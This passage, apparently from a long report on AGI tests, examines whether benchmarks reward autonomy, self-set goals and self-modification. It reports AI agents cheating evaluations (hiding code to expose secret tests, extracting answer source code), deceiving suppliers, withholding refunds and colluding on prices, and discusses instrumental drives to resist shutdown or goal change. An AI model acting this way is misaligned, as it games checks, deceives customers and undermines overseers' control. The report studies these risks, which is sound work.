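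OpenAI had already objected to the standard set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no leading model got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol solved all six once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. Both results are informative, because the standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions and the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its maker designed for it.

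OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize cautions in its own account that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals, and the real world mostly doesn't. ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmarks might evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and uses each improvement to make further ones. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that scored systems on recursive self-improvement would reward self-modification in its strong form.

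### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

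METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the probability is 0.8.

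A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. On a curve through those two points, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 30%. After METR corrected a mistake in its calculations the following month, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

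The interval is so wide because the tasks had become too easy. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the newest models failed relatively few of them, and later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. A revised suite in November added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new measure, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of work models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

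Other analysts have more confidence in the trend than in the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and found that those that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

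The word "horizon" also misleads people into thinking that an agent with a two-hour horizon can run for two hours by itself. METR stresses that the figure measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. But an agent does have to work through each task alone, with nobody to answer questions, until it finishes or runs out of time or tokens (the units of text that a model processes). METR writes its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so an agent has less to ask about than in most jobs and gains less by guessing. It also gets no credit for knowing when a question is worth asking.

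An agent can lose points for exceeding its permissions if evaluators notice. METR uses software and human reviewers to check runs for cheating, and changes the scores of runs where they find it. This was difficult with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR (2026) had tested in the same harness. Its time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. If the only penalty for cheating is that a success becomes a failure, cheating can't lower the score of an agent that would have failed anyway.

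### From a risk measure to a measure of progress

METR measures autonomous abilities partly because they are relevant to risk. In a progress report, METR (2025) said its capabilities work aimed to produce better predictors of abilities "which could lead to loss of control", and that the results would inform risk management by companies and governments. It still prioritizes evaluations that help assess autonomy-related risks.

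The chart still serves as a risk measure, but many readers now treat it as a general gauge of how far AI has come. ErnestScribbler notes that one writer has called it "the most important chart in the world". Forecasters extend its line to predict when AI will do a year's work unaided. Cotra, who now works at METR, considers time horizons the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

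A test meant to warn of danger needs a different scoring rule from one meant to measure achievement. Someone who wants to know whether a model could escape control needs an estimate of the most it can do. Deducting points for excessive independence would hide the danger, so METR is right not to. But anyone who treats the same score as an achievement is praising the model for finishing long tasks alone, and the score doesn't measure whether the model would have stopped when it should.

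There is also a dispute over how well the horizon measures progress. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates of METR's 80% horizon were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's day of work.

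METR tries to address this in its November update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research, and warn that these are getting harder to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the better models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". People judge this kind of task, so they could in principle mark down a design that oversteps its brief, whereas an automatic test can do that only if someone anticipated the problem.

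### Freelance and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to paid employment by testing agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and any accompanying files, and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a professional delivered for the same job, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, roughly twice what it reported for either its own Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

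Freelancers often ask the client questions before starting, such as whether a logo should work in black and white or whether the budget for a kitchen is fixed. The Index leaves out jobs that depend on dealing with a client, such as tutoring, and an agent working on the remaining ones has only the brief, so it must guess wherever the brief is vague. Evaluators see the deliverable, so an agent that used images without a licence would lose points only if this showed in the result. The Index is a reasonable measure of how much freelance work AI could take over, but it covers the work in which asking the client questions matters least.

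The same models look less capable on office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a small research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. A model may do nearly half of a set of freelance jobs as well as a professional and still fall short of Epoch's standard, because the two tests use different tasks and judge them differently.

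### Businesses run by AI

Companies run tests that closely resemble Suleyman's money-making test. The best known is Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson (2025) built at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. A model manages a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. Its score is its net worth at the end.

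In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude wrongly concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson wanted to test whether models could stay coherent over a long period. They were also thinking about risk, since an AI would need to acquire capital in many of the scenarios that safety researchers fear.

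By February 2026 a different problem had largely replaced the incoherence. In a harder, year-long version of the test, Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Its final balance averaged about $8,000, a record at the time. To increase its balance, it promised a customer a refund and deliberately didn't pay it, and it lied to suppliers about exclusive deals and about its other offers. In a version with several competing machines, it arranged with rivals to keep prices up. Andon Labs suspected that the model knew it was in a simulation, which makes the episode weaker evidence about how it would treat real customers. The episode still shows that the scoring rule has the same flaw as Suleyman's, because money kept by not paying a refund counts in full.

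A model told to do "whatever it takes" may be following instructions when it lies, so the tester is partly responsible for the dishonesty. Either way, Andon Labs set the final aim, and the model chose only how to pursue it.

When AI models have run real shops, their failures have been more often absurd than criminal. In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic let a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People restocked the shelves, and Claudius could ask them for physical help. The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who argued for them, and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. At one point it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer.

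A second phase, with newer models and better tools, mostly ended the losses. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. In this shop, some restraint improved the result. Checking a price doesn't raise profit when the first guess was right, but over many weeks the bad guesses show up as losses, while undetected fraud does not.

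### AI research

Benchmarks of AI research skill bear most directly on self-modification, because an AI that can do this research could help build its own successor. A recent example, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measures "research taste", the judgment researchers use to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It tested 20 models on eight problems in areas such as choosing training data, training language models and defending models against hostile prompts.

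TasteVal divides the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which designs experiments and interprets the results but cannot run the experiments' code. A fixed model, the Coder, runs them. One automatic monitor reviews each proposed experiment before the Coder sees it, and another reviews each report before the Researcher reads it. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip common in AI work, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

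Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same Coder. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. The main score, called a multiplier, is the expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time for the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it could typically match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly salary. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

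The implications for self-improvement depend on how well the result transfers to a real laboratory. If AI can get more from each hour of experiments, it can help produce better AI, which gets more still. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated probability that research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from 2030 to 2028. They describe these figures as naive extrapolations, since real AI research uses many chips at once and its results are much slower to check.

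Several of their other results are reasons for caution about the forecast. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified by originality contained a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced nothing new by that standard either.

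TasteVal measures an ability that strong self-modification would need, but the test does not involve a model changing itself or using that ability on a successor. Somebody else chooses the problem, and the systems the model trains are small and separate from the Researcher.

Its rules on misconduct and refusal are unusually clear. An AI auditor looks for scores that a model obtained by breaking the rules, and people confirm each case. They discard the offending submission but keep the run's best clean one. The auditor found no violations in the final submissions of the four leading models. Opus 5.5 and another Claude model refused to attempt one of the eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn treated these refusals as missing data instead of failures, so refusing did not lower the models' scores.

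The monitors didn't seem to reduce performance either. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when the job was divided and 0.80 when it did the whole job alone, which is no detectable difference.

Some tests of research ability give the model much less independence. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark checks whether a model prefers the same proposals for AI safety experiments as researchers do, so the model only has to give an opinion. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) keeps people in charge throughout. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training program with the help of an AI. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This was only a pilot, but it shows that a test can detect a better model while keeping people in charge of the work.

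### Which properties earn points?

The table uses the same four codes as before. "Rewards" under self-modification refers only to notes and other stored information, because none of these benchmarks requires a model to change its own weights.

| Benchmark | Can it ask a person for guidance? | Cost of exceeding permission | Autonomy | Self-set goals | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | No | Does not arise | Requires | Excludes | Rewards |
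| METR's time horizon | No | Credit for the run, if reviewers notice | Requires | Excludes | Omits |
| Remote Labor Index | No | None, unless it spoils the work | Requires | Excludes | Omits |
| Vending-Bench | No | None | Requires | Excludes | Rewards |
| TasteVal | No | The offending submission | Requires | Excludes | Omits |

Autonomy is the property that current benchmarks plainly reward, though only in its mild form. No benchmark gives points for preventing the testers from ending a run, and none of the five rewards self-set goals. Self-modification earns points mainly as note-taking, which helps a model apply what it learned in one level or month to later ones.

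More worrying, these benchmarks do little to penalize overstepping. None of them awards points for handing a task back, even where a sensible employee would have stopped to ask. An agent that commits a violation usually loses no more than the points it gained by it, and on Vending-Bench it can keep the whole gain. An agent optimizing only for its score would therefore have good reason to continue and little reason to stay within its permission.

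## Can a system be generally intelligent without these properties?

If general intelligence could not exist without autonomy, self-set goals and self-modification, a test for it would have to include them. But perhaps a system could match people across a wide range of mental tasks while waiting for approval, taking its goals from others and leaving its own weights unchanged. In that case, the test's designers could remove these requirements.

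People who think the properties are necessary make one of two claims. The conceptual claim is that nothing without goals of its own would count as intelligent, however well it performed. The engineering claim is that a system with little freedom might count as intelligent but would always perform worse than one with more.

### Does intelligence need something at stake?

Enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science, traces the mind to the work a body does to keep itself alive. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) applied this idea to machines. A favourite enactivist example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is food for the bacterium because its metabolism would stop without it. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but the temperature it maintains matters only to the people in the house.

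Set out in premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system has goals of its own only if some outcomes are better or worse for the system itself.
2. Outcomes are better or worse for a system only if it has to act in order to go on existing.
3. Organisms have to, because they constantly rebuild themselves out of food and energy. A computer program doesn't, because people keep the machine running whether or not the program succeeds.
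4. Without goals of its own, a system handles symbols that mean something to its users and nothing to itself.
5. Intelligence requires that things mean something to the system.

If a machine can be intelligent only by having goals that nobody gave it, then today's AI is not intelligent at all. Froese and Ziemke therefore want a machine that produces and maintains itself, and that adjusts its behaviour to stay within the conditions it can survive.

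The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds an argument about problems. Organisms live in what he calls a large world, where most problems are ill-defined. An algorithm works in a small world, towards a target that somebody else has already defined. He thinks it extremely unlikely that current methods will produce real AGI, as opposed to an imitation of it. (Jaeger also co-wrote the paper by Roli and colleagues, one of only two proposals in the earlier table that require self-set goals.)

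The enactive argument may be a good account of living agency and still leave open what it takes to solve problems, so someone can accept what it says about living things and reject its last premise. A proof is valid whether or not the theorem matters to the system that found it, and a correct diagnosis helps the patient just as much if the machine that made it has nothing at stake. Most of the twenty-four proposals define AGI by performance.

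Jaeger's point about ill-defined problems is harder to dismiss because it can be tested. If he is right, algorithms should do well on problems that someone has defined and badly on those that no one has. Some evidence fits this pattern, since models that complete long, well-specified software tasks still fall short of the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. But a new employee with no background information would struggle too, and the usual remedy is to explain the job. The pattern therefore gives no particular reason to blame the lack of a metabolism.

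A developer who used the enactive argument as a specification would also build a machine that has something to lose when people switch it off.

The best-known argument that intelligence and goals can vary independently is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Like Legg and Hutter's definition, this one treats the final goal as separate. A chess program, for example, scores the positions it might reach and searches for the best. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program searches just as deeply for moves that lead to its own checkmate.

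If the thesis is right, people can supply a system's final aim separately, so the system does not have to invent one to be intelligent. It does need subgoals, such as winning a pawn in a chess game. Philosophers who believe in moral facts sometimes object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is worth pursuing and change its aims to match. Even then, self-set goals would result from intelligence rather than be required for it.

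The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that a system could be intelligent with no goal at all, or that training will leave a system with the goal its designers intended. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) takes the thesis further than most people do. He argues that if any goal can go with any level of intelligence, then some very intelligent systems can have narrow, bounded goals, and not all intelligent systems need to be goal-seeking agents.

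### Would a tool always lose to an agent?

The engineering claim doesn't depend on definitions. Its best-known statement is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs in the market and be more intelligent.

The market argument is about speed. Suppose a person's checks take up a share h of the time a process needs, and AI makes the rest s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

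1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If human checks take up half the time in a process, improving the AI can at most double the overall speed. This helps explain the commercial demand for agents, but it doesn't show that a system that waits for human approval is less intelligent.

Gwern offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as intelligent as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can do, since it can always choose to answer questions and take no other action. The proof allows for a tie, and Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. That condition matters in practice because a developer gets whichever agent training happens to produce, and each extra option is another way to go wrong.

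The more persuasive part of the essay lists many cases in which making choices helps a system learn. Suppose a learner has to locate a cutoff between 0 and 1 using points labeled as above or below it. A learner that receives random points needs about a thousand to locate the cutoff to within a thousandth, while one that picks each point needs only ten, because it can halve the remaining interval every time. Gwern finds similar gains at every level of AI. Networks do better when they choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and how to design other networks.

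This establishes that learning systems benefit from making choices, but the word "agent" is very broad here. A network that decides which word in a sentence deserves more attention is an agent only in a very weak sense, and a person could answer all ten questions about the cutoff. Nothing in the catalogue requires a system to set its own goals, because someone else supplies the measure of success each time. Designing networks does come close to strong self-modification if the system designs its own successor.

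A short post called *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When a person asks an AI tool for the best plan to achieve something with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which may be unusually good at carrying out plans. So the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge. But the plan only takes effect if the person accepts it, and they can rule out such plans when asking.

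### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), leading researchers in reinforcement learning, make a newer case for independence. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They argue that AI trained on human writing and human approval will be limited because it can't discover strategies that the people judging it undervalue. For example, an AI trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and it could have corrected this mistake only by interacting with the world.

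Their remedy is an agent that learns continuously over months or years, acts in the world and takes its rewards from measured results. A health assistant, for example, might follow a user's sleep and exercise and adjust its advice. When the user says "improve my fitness", a separate network turns that request into a reward based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user becomes unhappy with the results, the network changes how it weighs these measurements.

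Silver and Sutton want much more autonomy and lasting learning than most current systems have, but they leave the final goal to the user. They acknowledge that such agents give people fewer opportunities to intervene. They also concede that earlier reinforcement learning produced superhuman players of Go and chess but never moved from closed games to open-ended problems. Breadth came from training on human text, which only requires a model to predict what comes next. This weakens the case that general intelligence needs autonomy and lasting learning.

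The argument about ceilings may still be right, since matching people is different from surpassing them, and the usual definition of AGI in this field requires only that a system match people.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explicitly mean the second in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. Output is novel if it becomes harder and harder to predict for an observer who has stopped studying the system. It is learnable if an observer who keeps studying the system gets better at predicting it. Television static is not open-ended because studying it never improves predictions, and a ticking clock is not open-ended because it soon produces nothing new.

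AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as open-ended in its narrow field because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and useful for them to learn from. But its only goal throughout was to win at Go. So a system can be open-ended in what it produces without choosing its own goal.

Self-set goals come closest to being necessary in research on "autotelic" agents, which invent their own goals to practise. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) surveys this research. An autotelic agent imagines a goal, such as stacking two blocks, tries to reach it and scores its own attempt. A common rule is to practise wherever progress is fastest. If an agent's success rate has risen from 20% to 40% at stacking blocks, but has stayed at 0% for juggling and 100% for pushing, it keeps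 practising stacking.

Nobody told the agent to stack blocks, but its designers decided that it should become good at many things and gave it a rule for choosing what to practise, so stacking is a subgoal by the definition used here. Invented goals could be harder to classify this way if an agent kept them after training and pursued them at the expense of its users' requests, but the argument for practice doesn't require an agent to do that.

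| Argument | Autonomy | Self-set goals | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactivism | Mild | Strong | Strong: the system rebuilds itself |
| Gwern | Mild | Subgoals only | Mild, and strong where systems design successors |
| Silver and Sutton | Mild, but for months or years | Subgoals only | Mild: lasting learning |
| Open-endedness | Mild | Subgoals only | Mild: lasting learning |
| Autotelic agents | Mild | Practice goals within a given aim | Mild: lasting learning |

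None of these arguments needs autonomy in its strong form. Only enactivism needs final aims that the system chose.

### General ability from bounded services

Drexler proposes thinking of general intelligence as a large collection of systems rather than a single mind. Each system in these "comprehensive AI services" performs particular tasks, and together they can do almost anything people want. The collection is general because one of its services is developing new services.

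Drexler argues that many definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence, and that engineers can separate the two. They are easy to confuse because a human doctor has to learn and work with the same brain. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. It asks a development service, which gathers examples, trains a model and tests it. People approve the model, and the hospital then uses it with its weights fixed. The model is highly competent but no longer learns. Similarly, a fleet of self-driving cars can pool its experience for one central system to learn from.

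He uses the same separation to explain how AI could improve AI without any agent rewriting itself. Automated research tools would produce better research tools, while people guided and monitored the process from outside the fastest part of the loop. He expects this would make self-modifying agents easier to build and less useful, because their builders would already have very capable services.

This removes self-modification from each service but not from the collection of services. If development services build better development services, the collection makes lasting changes to its own successors, which is self-modification in the strong form. The advantage is that people can inspect the changes at intermediate stages, though whether anyone does depends on permission rather than on the architecture.

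A project that needs fifty services over six months also needs a person or an agent to keep track of it. A person would be slower, and Drexler allows for an agent as one product among many. He lists the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour as a matter for further study. His forecast was partly right. Developers now put one broad model into many harnesses, where he expected more specialised parts, but companies do sell such models largely as bounded services. His claim that generality doesn't require a single independent agent doesn't depend on which designs sold best.

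### How a Scientist AI would work

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose "Scientist AI", a system that would have broad understanding but no goals in the world. They break agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and argue that an AI needs all three to pose a risk of escaping human control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goal-directedness and very few affordances. Anthony Aguirre describes a similar overlap between autonomy, generality and intelligence.

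It has two main parts. The first is a world model, which proposes theories to explain a body of data. Each theory gets a weight according to Bayes' rule,

weight ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

Simple theories that fit the evidence therefore get the most weight. If two theories fit equally well and one takes 10 more bits to state, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

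The second part is an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a weight of 0.7, the chance is 1%. Under the other, which has a weight of 0.3, it is 40%. The answer is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 13%. A system that used only the likelier theory would have answered 1%. No computer could average over every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly by training on examples that the world model generates.

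The system carries no memory from one question to the next. It is also supposed to distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that it learns from human writing by explaining it, because a model that imitates the writing may also pick up the writers' aims.

Bengio and colleagues suggest how a system could contribute to experimental science without acting as an agent. It would estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty. An experiment can help decide between two theories only if they predict different results. The system would propose experiments, a safety check would reject dangerous ones, and people would carry out the rest. This would provide much of the benefit that Gwern attributes to choosing one's own data, but only as fast as people could run the experiments.

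Both sides cite AlphaGo. Gwern argues that it became superhuman only after it stopped predicting human moves and started to play. Bengio and colleagues use it to show how far a system can get by practising on games generated from the rules, without interacting with the outside world. Both descriptions are accurate, but the rules of Go are known in advance, and a Scientist AI would have to learn how the rest of the world works. As of 2025, the proposed methods had worked only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

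A Scientist AI would also be easy to convert into an agent. A user could ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose safety checks, backed by law and regulation.

### What LawZero has added

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's design principle is that understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can be separated from preferences about the world. This extends the orthogonality thesis to intelligence with no final goal.

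The main published advance is a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). The argument requires that training never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, a condition the paper calls consequence-invariance. A predictor trained this way can forecast the effects of its answers, but training does not reward it for steering those effects.

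They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the data about equally well. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training carries no signal in favour of harm. Both claims still need experimental support, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

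The argument concerns safety more than ability. Its guarantees of accuracy hold only as data and computing power grow without limit. The paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for it. The account of why such a system might be safe is much better than it was in 2025, but no one has yet shown that the system could compete with the leading models.

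Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that a competitive system must search, use tools and gather information. They would put those actions in separate code that people can audit, and have the predictor judge each one. This partly concedes the objection, because the complete system would have a degree of autonomy even though its learned part had no goals. LawZero is now researching agentic extensions. Even the researchers on the most prominent project to build AI without agency seem to expect that people will want some autonomy in the finished product.

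### What did the proofs of 2026 require?

The 2026 results in mathematics and computer science are a better test than argument alone, because nobody can dismiss them as easy. The relevant facts in each case are who chose the problem, how long the system worked alone and whether it changed itself.

In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no method for solving 3-SAT could avoid exponential growth in the number of steps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

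People contributed more to other results. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), which refuted two more standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof. Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026) that in December a team of agents running on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

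People posed all of these problems decades ago. Even a model that picked the Exponential Time Hypothesis from a list by itself would have chosen among aims mathematicians already had. None of the results depended on a final aim that the system invented.

They did involve a good deal of autonomy, but an autonomous system's success doesn't prove that autonomy was necessary. Suppose a proof takes 10,000 steps and a person spends one minute approving each. The approvals would take about 167 hours and leave the proof unchanged. The need for autonomy within a task is therefore practical, and it grows with the length of the task. Pagano's role shows that a system can work at the frontier while receiving occasional guidance.

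An older case is more informative about self-modification because its makers described the method in detail. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof helped solve problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and, according to Silver and Sutton, generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) adds that people translated the contest problems into formal language by hand, and that some solutions took up to three days. While working on a contest problem, AlphaProof invented variations on it, practised on them and updated its weights.

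AlphaProof set its own practice goals and changed itself while it worked, but the contest's organisers chose the problems, and AlphaProof's engineers wrote the procedure it used to change itself. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that learning from experience is valuable. It also shows that such learning can take place in a sealed system that can act only on a proof checker.

The proofs are strong evidence against the idea that a machine needs something at stake before it can do original work. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's proof of another long-standing conjecture, about the limits of approximation, uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Jaeger could fairly reply that a theorem is the perfect small-world problem, since a computer can check the answer. The proofs are much weaker evidence about problems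 where nobody can say in advance what a good answer would look like.

Deciding which questions are worth answering is one of those problems, and a large part of what makes a great mathematician. A system that did it well would have an ability that these proofs don't demonstrate. But a test could assign the task "find a question that number theorists would want answered" and have people judge the results, without requiring the system to want anything for itself.

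## How hazardous are these properties, and what is the evidence?

General ability seems to need only mild forms of autonomy and self-modification, and it may not need self-set goals at all. A test could therefore lose little by leaving out the strong forms. How much this would improve safety depends on how much harm these properties do. For a long time, the case that they are hazardous rested on theory and small experiments. In 2026, however, AI agents from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests, and investigators published detailed accounts of what the agents did.

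### How each property causes harm

Autonomy does harm by removing the points at which a person could notice and stop an error. Suppose an agent takes n steps, each step has a probability p of being a serious mistake, and a supervisor catches a share c of the mistakes in time. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ.

If an agent makes one serious mistake per thousand steps on average, the chance of at least one in a 500-step task is about 39%. With a supervisor who catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance that at least one goes uncaught is about 5%. Real mistakes aren't independent, because an agent builds on its earlier errors, which makes early checks more valuable. But a supervisor who has approved 400 harmless steps probably isn't reading the next one very carefully.

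*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* gives the example of a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. A system with authority to respond by itself would not have waited for people to make that comparison.

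Self-set goals do harm in a different way, because the system's actions no longer depend on what anybody intended. A person who asks for a report on employment and gets one on football can easily see the failure, but if the system picked the topic, there is no request to compare the report with. More skill doesn't help, since a system that is better at pursuing an unwanted goal does more damage.

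Such an aim could arise because people told a system to choose one, or by accident in training. One kind of accident is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent but pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Nobody had given the agent the aim of reaching that end, although it hardly chose that aim in any rich sense.

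In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls the idea that AI can't have goals of its own "absolute nonsense". He writes that it is easy to produce systems with goals that nobody gave them, and that popular models rarely show this because their makers train it out of them.

Self-modification makes earlier safety tests unreliable, because the tested system is no longer the one running. If each change has a 99% chance of preserving a safety property, the chance that the property survives 80 changes is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. Testers could repeat their tests after every change, but a thorough evaluation can take weeks, while a change to an agent's code may take minutes. The mild form of self-modification has a smaller version of the same problem, because an agent that has read a year of its own notes may behave differently from the fresh copy that passed the test.

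### Why an ordinary goal might be enough

A system might cause serious trouble even if it doesn't choose any final goal, because some subgoals, called instrumental goals, help with almost everything. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 alongside his orthogonality thesis. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems, sell shoes or cure a disease will usually do better if it keeps running, gets more computing power and money, becomes more capable, and prevents anyone from changing its goal. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to stay on to fetch coffee.

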